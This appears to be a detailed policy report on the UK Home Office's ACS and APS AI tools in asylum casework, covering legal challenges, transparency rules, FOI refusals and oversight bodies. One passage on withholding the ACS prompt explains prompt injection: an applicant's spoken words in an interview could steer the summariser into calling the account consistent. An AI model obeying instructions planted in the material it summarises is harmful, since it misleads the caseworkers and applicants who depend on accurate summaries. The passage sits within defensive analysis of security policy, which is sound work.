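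The duty of candour also depends on the department searching its files properly and reporting what it finds. In *HM* (2022), asylum seekers who had arrived in small boats challenged the seizure of their mobile phones. The Home Office at first denied having a policy of taking phones from everyone who arrived that way. It later admitted that it had one and accepted that it had breached the duty, but the policy came to light only because the claimants continued their case after the denial.

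Applicants also need an arguable case to get permission, but they may need the Home Office's documents to make one. Before bringing a claim, they can send a formal letter asking whether the caseworker used ACS or APS and requesting the output. An access request under data protection law may get them the same document. Someone who has the summary can compare it with the transcript and the refusal letter. If all three survive and an invented fact appears in both the summary and the letter, it will be hard to deny that the caseworker relied on ACS. It is harder to prove that an omission in the summary caused the same omission in the letter, because a caseworker might have missed the fact without AI.

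Someone who learns of an error after losing their appeal can send the Home Office further submissions with the new evidence. If the department refuses the submissions but accepts that they amount to a fresh claim, the person has another right of appeal. Otherwise, they have to seek judicial review to challenge the refusal.

### How tribunals treat AI errors by applicants and lawyers

Tribunals have dealt with AI errors by applicants and their lawyers more often than with AI errors by the Home Office. In *AA v Home Secretary*, decided on 5 October 2026, the First-tier Tribunal heard the appeal of a man who said he belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, writes that a witness's supporting letter ended with a leftover offer to adapt the text into a formal affidavit.

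The judge recognised this as something a chatbot would write and asked the witness about it. The witness said he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and had his daughter check the translation against the original. The judge called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had noticed the sentence before the applicant's solicitors did. The Home Office's representative argued that the witness's account of the applicant's involvement went further than the applicant's own. He did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because AI had translated it.

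This is a sensible way to treat such evidence. The judge found out how the witness had used AI and who had checked the result, and the witness could answer questions about what he had meant. A judge who took the same approach to an ACS summary would ask whether anyone who understood the interview had compared the summary with it.

Judges are much harsher with lawyers who cite cases that do not exist. In *UK and R (on the application of Munir) v Secretary of State* (2026), three Upper Tribunal judges considered the conduct of lawyers who had cited cases invented by AI. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the judges said lawyers must make sure their arguments are factually and legally accurate. They referred a supervising solicitor to the profession's regulator, but took no further action against another practitioner, who had already reported himself.

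The judges also warned that uploading a client's documents to a tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain and breaches confidentiality. The Home Office would reply, fairly, that it uses a private service under contract.

In an earlier case, a barrister relied on a supposed Court of Appeal decision called *Y (China)*. The Upper Tribunal gave him a recent judgment on the misuse of AI and asked him to think again over lunch. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that he said after the break that "ChatGPT research" had confirmed the case was real. He later said he had meant *YH (Iraq)*, a real case. The tribunal referred him to his regulator.

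A caseworker who cited an invented document would not face the same consequences, because caseworkers have no professional regulator. The tribunal can cancel the decision and criticise the department, as it did over the Moroccan note, but any discipline is up to the Home Office. Lawyers who represent the department in court, though, have the same duties as other lawyers.

There is no good count of how often each side makes these mistakes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents from all kinds of UK courts. People representing themselves account for 64 and lawyers for 18, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these numbers do not show which group makes the most errors. They also depend on what judges notice, and judges may never notice a false account of an interview because it is harder to check than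 a false case name.

### What the Immigration and Asylum Bill would change

The government's Immigration and Asylum Bill would replace the First-tier Tribunal with an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority for appeals against asylum decisions and some other immigration and nationality decisions. The Authority's adjudicators would not be judges and would not need legal qualifications, and the Home Office would appoint its senior members, according to the Helen Bamber Foundation's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*. The Upper Tribunal would remain above the Authority.

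The Bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons in July 2026, as EIN's *Bar Council warns against Government plan to replace judge-led immigration appeals system* reports. MPs were then due to examine it in detail at committee stage.

The government's main reason for the change is delay. A spokesperson told LBC that the government was "replacing the broken appeals system" to end long waits and repeat applications, and to move people out of asylum hotels sooner. In a debate on an earlier bill, published by Parallel Parliament as *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill Debate*, a minister promised that the new appeals body would be "fully independent of government".

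Amnesty International UK's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Bill 105)* (2026) disputes the case for the proposed authority, arguing that government policy caused the backlog. The previous government stopped deciding many claims. The present one started again, but applied stricter rules from the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, which contains the two-stage test, and refusals rose sharply. The share of Afghans granted asylum fell from about 96% to 34%. Amnesty says the government should repeal those rules and improve its decisions. It calls the proposed authority "manifestly less independent and less professional" than the tribunal, and expects more cases to go to the higher courts as a result.

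According to the official statistics, asylum appeals rose steeply from late 2023 because of the Home Office's work on its old claims, which partly supports Amnesty's account. But the tribunal has been closing fewer cases than it receives, so it needs more capacity whatever caused the rise. The government has not explained why it could not simply appoint more judges, though lay adjudicators may be quicker to recruit.

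An applicant with a bad AI summary would gain a lot from a faster appeal, but would also need an adjudicator who listened to them, read the transcript and was willing to disagree with the Home Office. An adjudicator without a law degree could do all of that, but might find it harder to decide whether fairness required the Home Office to disclose the summary, or to deal with a refusal letter that applied the wrong standard of proof. The Bill would also require adjudicators to have regard to the public interest, according to *The Immigration and Asylum Bill will deepen harm to refugees* by the charity JRS UK, which objects to this as a threat to their independence.

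## The government's own AI rules and what the Home Office has disclosed

The Home Office has only partly followed the government's rules on how departments should use AI and what they should tell the public about it. It has not listed either asylum tool in the government's public register, and it has refused to release the ACS prompt.

### What the AI Playbook asks for

The Government Digital Service published the AI Playbook, which sets out ten principles as guidance for officials, on 10 February 2025. In their legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, Allen, Masters and Jackson compare ACS and APS with the most relevant principles.

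Departments should know a tool's limitations and have "the right assurance in place", which means measuring how well the tool works and managing its risks. They should also document how they review problems and have a board to oversee AI. The Home Office has done some of this through its pilots and its inbox for reporting errors, but it has published neither an accuracy figure for APS nor an acceptable error rate for either tool. In their April 2026 answers, ministers described testing and quality checks but did not mention a board. The Open Rights Group also notes that the Home Office is slow to update its country documents. Comparing an APS answer with a CPIN would not reveal that the CPIN was out of date.

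The principle of meaningful human control requires a person to have real influence over the result, not just approve what a computer produces. The Home Office complies on paper, but the barristers are not satisfied that it does in practice, because busy caseworkers may rely on the summary.

Departments should also choose the right tool, which will sometimes not be AI. The barristers suggest rewriting the country documents, indexing the transcripts, and recruiting more caseworkers or training them better. They also ask why APS is more useful than the "find" function in ordinary software, which cannot invent anything. That comparison is a little unfair, since the caseworkers who worked without APS in the pilot could presumably use the find function and still took longer. The barristers' suggestion to use AI only for straightforward claims that are likely to succeed is more promising, because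 a mistake would be less likely to lead to a wrongful refusal. They say Canada uses AI this way.

The Home Office does worst on openness. The Playbook encourages departments to consult outside groups and tells them to be open about where and how they use AI. The barristers knew of no such consultation on ACS or APS. Alex Norris, then the minister for asylum, told MPs in an answer published on Parallel Parliament that the department does not give applicants details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this. He treated a language model like any other office software, the approach the Playbook is meant to replace.

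The barristers conclude that the Home Office either is not following the Playbook or has published too little to remove serious concerns that it isn't. These are different findings, because the department may have compared several alternatives to ACS without publishing the records. In that case, it would have chosen its tool properly but failed to be open about it.

### The minister's answer about timing

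In its June briefing, the Open Rights Group wrote that the Home Office had confirmed it "did not follow the UK AI Playbook principles". Norris's answer of 20 April 2026, on Parallel Parliament, is less clear. When an MP asked whether the department used the Playbook for its asylum tools, he replied that it follows government guidance "for all AI development", but that the development and delivery of the pilots "predated the AI Playbook". He did not say whether anyone had applied the Playbook since.

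He was right about the dates. The last pilot ended in December 2024, two months before the Playbook was published. The Open Rights Group objects that both full rollouts came after publication. APS reached every caseworker five months after it, and ACS fourteen months after. This is a good objection because the Playbook covers the use of AI as well as its development, and the Home Office had time to check each tool against it before the rollout. In October the Open Rights Group reported that the department had made no effort to make the tools comply.

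The timing does not fully excuse the pilots either. The Playbook replaced the Generative AI Framework for HM Government, which came out in January 2024, four months before the first ACS pilot. The Framework had ten very similar principles, including meaningful human control and openness. The Government Digital Service also consulted the Home Office, among other departments, while preparing the Playbook, so its contents are unlikely to have surprised the department.

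### Whether the Playbook binds the Home Office

A public body must follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. In *Mandalia* (2015), the Home Office refused a student's visa because he had sent too few bank statements. Its instructions required caseworkers to ask for missing documents in such cases, but nobody had asked him. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was unlawful.

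The barristers think it unlikely that this duty applies to the Playbook as a whole. The instructions in *Mandalia* told caseworkers what to do with a particular kind of application, but a principle such as "you use the right tools for the job" leaves almost everything to the department. They add that the duty would apply if the Home Office issued its own policy on AI in asylum decisions, and might apply if a future Playbook gave firmer instructions about particular kinds of decision. This gives the department a reason not to write its own policy.

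The barristers expect the Playbook to matter indirectly. What is reasonable or fair depends on the context, and a judge could look to the government's own guidance to decide what a careful department would have done. A claimant arguing that the Home Office should have measured the accuracy of APS could point out that the government tells departments to do this kind of testing. The barristers also think that a department that ignored the Playbook might struggle to justify indirect discrimination by an AI tool.

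The Open Rights Group's October report overstates this advice. According to its summary, the barristers concluded that failing to follow the Playbook and align with domestic and international law is "likely to be unlawful". The barristers used those words about not telling applicants about AI, and based that conclusion on the common law duty of fairness.

### The public register of algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is more specific than the Playbook, so it is easier to tell whether a department has complied. Officials fill in a template about each tool, and the government publishes the result in an online register. The template covers how officials use the tool, how it works and how it affects decisions, according to the Open Government Partnership. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers, a short explanation for the public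 and a more technical one for specialists. A full record names the supplier and the model and describes the risks and impact assessments, so records for ACS and APS would answer several questions the Home Office has left open.

The government made the standard mandatory for departments on 6 February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details that December and put the Home Office in the first group of departments to comply. The rules cover any tool, in a pilot or in full use, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. Meaningfully assisting a decision can count as significant influence, so the Home Office could not exclude ACS by calling it an aid.

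The policy gives one example very close to ACS: a language model that summarises text from the public for officials who will make decisions based on the summary. The example uses consultation responses, which affect any one person much less than an asylum interview does. The policy has no equally close example for APS. It excludes chatbots used for purely internal purposes such as IT support, but APS helps caseworkers decide what will happen to particular people, so the policy almost certainly covers it.

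Under the policy, departments can leave out sensitive information, using mostly the same exemptions as in freedom of information law. They should usually publish a less detailed record, and withhold the whole record only in rare cases, such as when they cannot admit that a tool exists. The Home Office cannot use that reason, because it has published an evaluation of both tools. Departments should also not interpret commercial secrecy too broadly, and they cannot use cost as a reason for not publishing.

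According to Illingworth, the Home Office says the records are missing because development began before the standard became mandatory, and that they "are being completed retrospectively". The first ACS pilot began three months after the standard became mandatory. Some delay was understandable at that stage. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) describes a phased rollout from March 2024, in which departments first had to identify their tools, and the detailed policy appeared only as the pilots were ending. But the rules apply to tools in current use, whenever development began, and by October 2026 every caseworker had had APS for 15 months.

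The Home Office's best defence is in *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), which tells departments to publish a record "or show how you plan to publish" one. It gives no deadline, so a department that is still writing its records may technically be complying. A department that ignores the commitment may have to explain why when it seeks approval for technology spending, but the request will not automatically fail.

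In December 2024, the House of Lords debated Lord Clement-Jones's bill on public authorities' use of algorithms. In a letter after the debate, filed under UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, a minister wrote that the existing policy was "sufficient to deliver meaningful transparency". The two asylum tools are evidence against this, since both reached every caseworker without a record.

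Other public bodies have registered similar tools. Illingworth found entries for summarising tools from the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate. The register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, also lists a tool that helps probation officers search their contact logs, a task much like the one APS performs. When Illingworth checked on 23 October 2026, the Home Office had one entry, for a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity.

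The problem extends beyond the Home Office. According to Bot Mutiny, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told WIRED that her team had found 11 high-risk AI systems in use across government but missing from the register. The 11 systems include ACS and APS.

### What freedom of information requests produced

Illingworth and WIRED report that the Open Rights Group made ten freedom of information requests. Illingworth says the Home Office refused five of them because answering would cost too much. The group's October report lists six responses among its sources. If all six came from those ten requests, at least one must have been a refusal on cost.

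Others have also requested information about the tools. The table shows the main results of all known requests, including the Open Rights Group's.

| Information requested | Result | Home Office's reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Refused in July 2025; data protection assessments later released with redactions | The tools were at an early stage |
| The ACS prompt | Refused | Cyber security and abuse of the system |
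| Whether applicants are told about ACS | Answered: they are not | None |
| Technical details, staff guidance and training data | Answered in February 2026 with little of substance | Training data belongs to the companies that created it |
| Whether the tools would join the ATRS register | Refused in December 2025 | Too much work |
| Information about the evaluation of the pilots | Refused; regulator upheld the refusal in June 2026 | Policy formulation and confidentiality |
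| Results of the live ACS checks and how specialists mark them | Released in 2026 | None |

Some of these refusals are reasonable. The ICO accepted that the Home Office could withhold information about the pilot evaluation, partly because it was supplied in confidence. The department may also know little about GPT-4o's training data, because OpenAI has never published a full account of it. But the Home Office could still have described the interviews it used to develop and test ACS.

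Refusals on cost are harder to judge. A government department can refuse a request that would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, and it can add together similar requests that the same person or group makes within 60 working days. A campaign that sends many detailed requests can easily exceed that limit. Finding out whether the Home Office plans to register two tools should not take 24 hours, but it refused to answer that question along with several others, and one of those may have pushed the request over the limit.

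The department also took longer than the normal limit of 20 working days to respond. The Open Rights Group asked for technical details and staff guidance in October 2025 and got its answer on 6 February 2026, after complaining to the regulator.

### Whether security justifies withholding the prompt

Publishing the prompt could plausibly create a security risk, although the barristers could not see how. A language model processes its instructions and the interview as one stream of text, so an applicant might say something that the model would treat as an instruction, such as a request to describe the account as consistent. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Someone who knew the exact prompt could word such a request more effectively.

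But the applicant would have to say this to an interviewer, often through an interpreter, and it would then appear in a transcript that the caseworker must read. Keeping the prompt secret would not prevent the attempt, because general phrases sometimes work on models whose instructions the attacker has never seen. A successful attack would produce a misleading summary but would not decide the claim. If one false sentence in an interview could seriously mislead caseworkers through ACS, the Home Office would need a better defence than keeping the prompt secret.

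The Home Office already publishes its guidance on how caseworkers assess credibility, so although it might also worry that applicants would adapt their evidence to the prompt, they would gain little by doing so. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude chat apps, even though any user can try to manipulate the model.

A real prompt might contain details that the Home Office should protect, such as the names of internal systems or the wording of a security filter. It could redact these and publish the rest, or describe the prompt in general terms. A general description would tell lawyers most of what they need to know and give an attacker very little. Security concerns therefore justify some redactions, but not complete secrecy.

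### Conflicting accounts of training and readiness

The Open Rights Group found conflicting official accounts of how mature the tools are and of caseworkers' training.

| Date | Training | How ready the tools were |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | – | Both were at an early stage, according to the refusal to release the impact assessments |
| 13 April 2026 (Parallel Parliament) | All staff had to take a general course called "AI for all" in 2025, and caseworkers had "comprehensive training" on APS | APS was fully rolled out, and ACS would follow that month |
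| 21 April 2026 (Parallel Parliament) | – | ACS was still in development and testing |
| 28 April 2026, one answer | All caseworkers had comprehensive training on APS | ACS was not yet operational |
| 28 April 2026, another answer (Parallel Parliament) | – | ACS had become operational on 27 April |
| By October 2026 | The Home Office had refused to tell the Open Rights Group how it trained staff | The tools were still in "early deployment" |

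The contradiction between the 28 April answers probably has an innocent explanation. One refers to "today 27/04", so an official evidently wrote it the day before MPs received it. A colleague may have drafted the other before ACS went live.

The repeated claim that the tools are at an early stage is harder to excuse. The Home Office used it to justify withholding the impact assessments in July 2025, the same month it gave APS to every caseworker. Once a tool is in national use, applicants are exposed to its mistakes, so the public has more reason to see the assessments, even if the tool still needs further development.

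The minister's April answers on training are consistent but incomplete. He described no training on ACS, even though he promised in one answer that it would be rolled out within weeks. He also admitted that APS had no standard operating procedure, meaning step-by-step instructions for staff on how to use it. In June the Open Rights Group criticised him for citing a generic course without saying what it covered or how long it took. He also gave no details of the separate APS training, which the group did not mention. The ICO is investigating the refusal to say how staff use the tools and how they learned to use them.

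### Why there is no independent audit

The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit of ACS or APS. Illingworth quotes its explanation that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". This argument has some merit for a tool that is changing quickly, because caseworkers might no longer use the audited version by the time the audit is finished. It is much weaker for APS, which had been in full use for over a year.

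Waiting is also risky, because caseworkers are deciding real claims in the meantime. An auditor could start by comparing a few hundred random ACS summaries with their transcripts, recording omissions as well as false statements, and repeat the check after each major change to ACS. Home Office analysts plan further evaluations, which could use the same method. But the analysts would be assessing a project that their department has defended in Parliament, and the department would decide how much of the results to publish.

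## How ministers, MPs, lawyers and watchdogs responded

Much of what the Open Rights Group published on 12 October 2026 came from two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy (Labour) and Carla Denyer (Green), who had spent months questioning ministers about ACS and APS. After the report, the Home Office defended the tools and did not offer to suspend them, but promised updated evaluations. The Chief Inspector has reportedly asked the Open Rights Group for information, and the data protection regulator is investigating one of the Home Office's refusals to disclose information.

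### The MPs' questions and letters

Between March and August 2026, the two MPs tabled eleven written questions and sent the minister two letters, according to the Open Rights Group. Alex Norris replied to the first letter on 22 June, and his successor, Anna Turley, replied to the second on 7 August.

Three of the questions appear in Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Ribeiro-Addy*. On 25 March she asked how the Home Office made sure the tools complied with data protection and equality law, whether caseworkers had operating procedures and guidance for both tools, and whether APS generated or informed decisions. The department answered the second and third questions with the same six paragraphs. She learned that APS had no standard operating procedure, but not whether ACS had one.

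In April an MP asked how applicants were told about AI and how errors were dealt with. Norris said the department did not give applicants details about AI. On errors, he referred only to existing quality control and "two-way feedback mechanisms", according to Parallel Parliament. He did not describe any way for an applicant to report a mistake.

Norris told Ribeiro-Addy in April that specialists were still testing APS, but Turley confirmed in August that they had stopped. Both statements may have been true at the time. Ministers do not have to tell an MP when a correct answer goes out of date, so someone had to ask again to find out about the change.

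The Open Rights Group used the early answers in its June briefing for MPs, published with SOAS, a University of London college. The group wrote that a feedback inbox was the only oversight of the tools. That was wrong on the public record, because Norris had also described specialist testing and the usual quality checks. The group also wrote that caseworkers did not have to verify AI text against the source material. It did not mention that ministers say caseworkers must read all the evidence. Its claim is still narrowly defensible, because having to read the evidence is not quite the same as having to compare the summary with it.

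### What a minister has to answer

MPs can ask ministers for information in written questions, and Parliament publishes the replies. The Ministerial Code tells ministers to be as open as possible, and a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to resign. But nobody can force a minister to give a full answer. The Speaker does not rule on whether a reply is good enough, and ministers can decline to answer if the information would cost too much to collect or disclosing it would be against the public interest. An MP who gets a poor answer cannot appeal to a regulator, as someone who makes a freedom of information request can.

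The April answers on Parallel Parliament to MPs' written questions about the tools came 4 to 19 days after the MPs asked, whereas the Open Rights Group waited more than three months for technical details under freedom of information law.

MPs generally cannot repeat a question that a minister has recently answered or refused to answer. UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps clerks enforce this rule by listing earlier questions that are at least 80% similar to a new one. Staff then decide whether the new question is a duplicate. An MP who gets a vague answer therefore has to ask a narrower question without knowing what the department left out.

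Kevin Hollinrake, a Conservative MP, asked in August what assessment had been made of the accuracy of the clerks' tool, and received a vague answer. Nick Smith, replying for the body that runs the House of Commons, gave no accuracy figure but said that staff found the tool helpful and remained responsible for reviewing the questions.

Some parliamentary questions also go unanswered because the session ends. Several that Ribeiro-Addy asked in April on other subjects received only a statement that it had not been possible to reply before prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session, though Beyond the Vote still labels them "Answered". The questions about asylum tools got proper replies, but the approaching deadline may help explain why Norris gave MPs conflicting answers on 28 April about whether ACS was operational.

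Parliament has stronger powers than written questions. A select committee can question ministers and officials in public and follow up when they avoid a point. The House of Commons can also demand government documents by passing a motion called a humble address. Such a motion could in principle obtain the ACS prompt or the full impact assessments, but a government with a majority can usually defeat it.

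### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office gave its main public response to WIRED, whose story Bot Mutiny summarised on 27 October. A spokesperson repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation.

The department had said much the same in March, when The Independent asked about the legal opinion. "AI will not decide asylum claims," a spokesperson said, according to *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, Newswav's repost of the newspaper's article. The department gave the Guardian another version of this defence in late October.

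This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the tools decide claims. Ribeiro-Addy came close to suggesting that when she told WIRED it was not appropriate for "machines" to do work that depends on facts and an understanding of harm. But the Open Rights Group's main findings were that summaries were inaccurate, few checks were made and applicants were not told. The Home Office did not dispute any of these findings in the statements these outlets quoted, and it would have struggled to dispute the failure figures, which came from its own specialists.

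The spokesperson also told WIRED that the department had "already committed to publishing updated evaluations" of the rollout, but the quoted statement includes no publication date. By 23 October, Illingworth had found neither an evaluation nor the updated equality assessments that ministers had promised in April.

The Home Office also plans to use AI more widely. In a written answer published by UK Parliament, it told MPs that its future reviews of refugees' status would build on efficiencies, including both tools, that had already led to record numbers of initial decisions. In these reviews, caseworkers would reconsider a refugee's position when their circumstances or conditions in their country had changed significantly. A mistake by either tool could then affect someone who already has protection.

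The claim about record decisions overstates ACS's role. Caseworkers made fewer decisions per month after its rollout than in the same period a year earlier, so ACS is unlikely to have caused the record. APS could have contributed, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

### What the Chief Inspector can do

WIRED reported that the Chief Inspector might investigate the tools. The main evidence comes from Sara Alsherif, who runs the Open Rights Group's work on migrants' digital rights. She told WIRED that the inspectorate had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year. The inspectorate has not announced an inspection and would not confirm what it was considering. It said it knew about concerns over AI tools and pointed to its earlier finding that the reliability of APS varied.

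The next inspection plan will probably appear in spring 2027, since ICIBI (2026) published the current one on 2 April. The Chief Inspector can also inspect topics outside the plan, but the results could still take a long time. In the recent inspection of asylum casework, the staff survey closed in August 2025. According to an update on ICIBI's *Inspection work in progress* (2017), the inspector sent the report to the Home Secretary on 5 March 2026, and ministers published it in June. If inspectors surveyed staff about the AI tools in April 2027 and worked at the same pace, ministers would publish the results in early 2028.

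An inspection could still be very useful because inspectors can interview caseworkers and examine case files, which would let them compare summaries with transcripts that outsiders cannot see. Under the UK Borders Act 2007, the Chief Inspector assesses how efficiently and effectively the Home Office does its immigration work. This includes the information about other countries that the department gives its officials, so APS fits well within the inspector's remit. The current ICIBI plan lists a completed inspection of country information on Afghanistan and Colombia.

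The Chief Inspector cannot order the Home Office to suspend or change a tool, and cannot overturn an applicant's refusal. Inspectors make recommendations, and the department decides whether to accept them. It often does, and in one case described by the Electronic Immigration Network it accepted all three in full. Inspectors must send their reports to the Home Secretary, who lays them before Parliament and so controls when they are published. She can remove material that would harm national security or endanger someone.

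In June the Open Rights Group had also suggested involving the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, a group of experts that advises the Chief Inspector on the Home Office's country documents. The group has its own chapter in ICIBI's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration Annual Report*. Its members would be well qualified to judge whether an APS answer left out something important about a country. The October recommendations do not mention the group, even though APS is no longer regularly tested.

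### What the Information Commission can do

The Information Commission, which replaced the ICO, can give the Home Office binding orders. The Open Rights Group and the Public Law Project have sent it their findings, according to Bot Mutiny. The Commission is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell the Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and how the department trained them.

That investigation is about access to information. If the regulator decides the refusal was wrong, it can order the Home Office to release what it withheld. The Home Office could appeal to a tribunal, but if it ignored the order, the High Court could treat that as contempt. The regulator may instead side with the Home Office, as it did in June over information about the pilot evaluation.

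An order to release the training materials could help claimants in a judicial review if the materials showed that the Home Office had taught caseworkers that reading a summary was enough. Clear instructions to read the whole transcript would instead strengthen the Home Office's defence.

The regulator has wider powers under data protection law to demand information, audit an organisation, order it to change or stop its use of personal data, and fine it. WIRED's account does not mention a data protection investigation into ACS, but in March 2024 the regulator issued the Home Office with an enforcement notice over a pilot that tracked migrants with GPS tags. It found that the Home Office had not properly assessed the intrusion into people's privacy or given them clear enough information. Critics make similar complaints about ACS, though summarising an interview is very different from constantly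 tracking someone.

A reprimand would be less severe, and the regulator has often preferred one to a fine when dealing with public bodies. This formal public criticism could embarrass the Home Office but would not require it to stop using ACS.

### The wider report of 27 October

Two weeks after its report on ACS and APS, the Open Rights Group published *Automated Discrimination*, a 105-page study by Fabio Chiusi of AI across the immigration system. According to the group's *New report*, the study covers tools that estimate asylum seekers' ages, search phones, prioritise cases and mark suspected sham marriages with a red or green light. It also covers border surveillance by drones, satellites and autonomous towers.

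Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* describes Home Office tests of live facial recognition at the port of Holyhead to find people subject to deportation orders. Chiusi also describes Cerberus, a project intended to identify potential threats at the border. He writes that the public cannot even tell whether it uses fixed rules or machine learning. His recommendations include stronger regulation of high-risk systems, more public accountability and less dependence on powerful technology companies.

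The group says these systems operate in "near total secrecy" and that officials routinely cite national security when they withhold information. This describes border surveillance better than the two asylum tools, ACS and APS. The Home Office has published an evaluation of both, released the results of its live checks on ACS and answered many questions from MPs. Its known reasons for withholding the rest include cost, cyber security and policy formulation. These refusals may still be wrong, but challenging them requires different arguments from challenging a claim of national security.

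Chiusi's study adds little new evidence about the accuracy of summaries. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, he warns that AI can misstate an interview or add information that was not in it. The study is more useful as context, because the Home Office might use several of these systems on the same asylum applicant, for example to search their phone, estimate their age and then summarise their interview.

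MPs from three parties supported the study: Ribeiro-Addy, Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party and Siân Berry of the Greens. In her foreword, Ribeiro-Addy criticised the Home Office's reluctance to publish documents explaining how it uses AI in asylum cases, and asked why people with the least power should bear the greatest risks. Wishart wrote that a "quicker wrong decision is not an improvement", and that applicants need to know about the technology so they can challenge its mistakes.

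The Home Office could address Wishart's criticism and keep using ACS if it told applicants about the tool and let them correct the summary. The Open Rights Group wants to ban such tools from asylum decisions. The Home Office could therefore satisfy the campaigners who want better safeguards without satisfying those who object to the technology itself.

The study kept the subject in the news into November. *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns* (Elton, 2026), a Big Issue article, explains that the study's subtitle refers to the "hostile environment", a set of policies from 2012 designed to make life difficult for people without legal immigration status. Those policies did not mainly target people waiting for an asylum decision. The phrase expresses the group's view of the Home Office's motives, which the evidence about ACS and APS cannot prove.

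### Lawyers and refugee organisations

Legal criticism of the tools began well before October. Computing reported that Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and the law, gave The i Paper official documents about the ACS pilot in 2025. In *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, SOAS later invited lawyers and policymakers to a seminar on the "legality and dangers" of the pilot. The seminar took place in Portcullis House, where many MPs have their offices.

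The legal opinion of March 2026 then gave critics more specific arguments, but some critics described its conclusion too broadly. The barristers wrote that the failure to inform applicants was likely to be unlawful. The headline of Open Rights Group's press release, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, applies that conclusion to the use of AI, while the first sentence applies it to the failure to inform applicants. By June the group was telling MPs that the tools themselves were "likely unlawful". The European Council on Refugees and Exiles (ECRE), a network of refugee organisations, was more careful, telling its readers that the use of AI "may be unlawful".

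If the lack of notice is the only unlawful part, the Home Office could fix the problem by telling applicants about the tools, but if the tools themselves are unlawful, it would have to withdraw or redesign them.

Some of the lawyers and academics who have examined the tools most closely accept some uses of AI in asylum work. The barristers accept that summaries can be a lawful aid, and Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen think AI might be useful for prompting officials to look again at a case. They object mainly to how the Home Office uses the technology and how little it has tested it.

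Alsherif told WIRED that few migrant organisations or legal practitioners were aware that the tools were being used. If she is right, the small number of known complaints is weak evidence of how well ACS works. A lawyer who has never heard of it will not ask for the summary, and may blame the caseworker for a mistake that came from the model.

### What happened to the recommendations

The Open Rights Group made four recommendations in October. The table shows the position as reported by the end of that month.

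| Recommendation to the Home Office | Reported response |
|---|---|
| Suspend both tools and help affected applicants | The department defended the tools and offered neither a suspension nor help for applicants |
| Commission an independent evaluation and audit, and publish the findings | It had no plans for an independent audit, but promised updated evaluations |
| Ask the Chief Inspector to open an inspection | The inspectorate reportedly asked the group for information, but had not confirmed an inspection |
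| Use no AI in asylum decisions without proper consultation and compliance with the law and human rights | Both tools remained in use, and the department had not announced a consultation |

The first recommendation is the hardest for the Home Office to accept, because it would have to stop using tools it has repeatedly defended and plans to use more. The group's published summary does not explain how to help affected applicants. The Home Office could start by telling people it has refused since the rollout whether their caseworker used ACS, and sending them any summary the tool produced. Anyone whose summary contains a serious error could then ask the Home Office to reconsider their case.

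The promised evaluations would meet only part of the second recommendation, because the department would be assessing its own tools. On the third, the Chief Inspector does not need to wait for a Home Office request, but one would help by showing that ministers were willing to have someone outside the department test their claims.

The group's June recommendations were easier to check, and the Home Office has made some progress on them. The group asked it to publish the full impact assessments and add both tools to the public register of algorithms. By October the department had disclosed redacted data protection assessments and said it was completing the register entries. The four October recommendations include neither demand, although completing the register entries would be one of the quickest ways for the Home Office to answer its critics.
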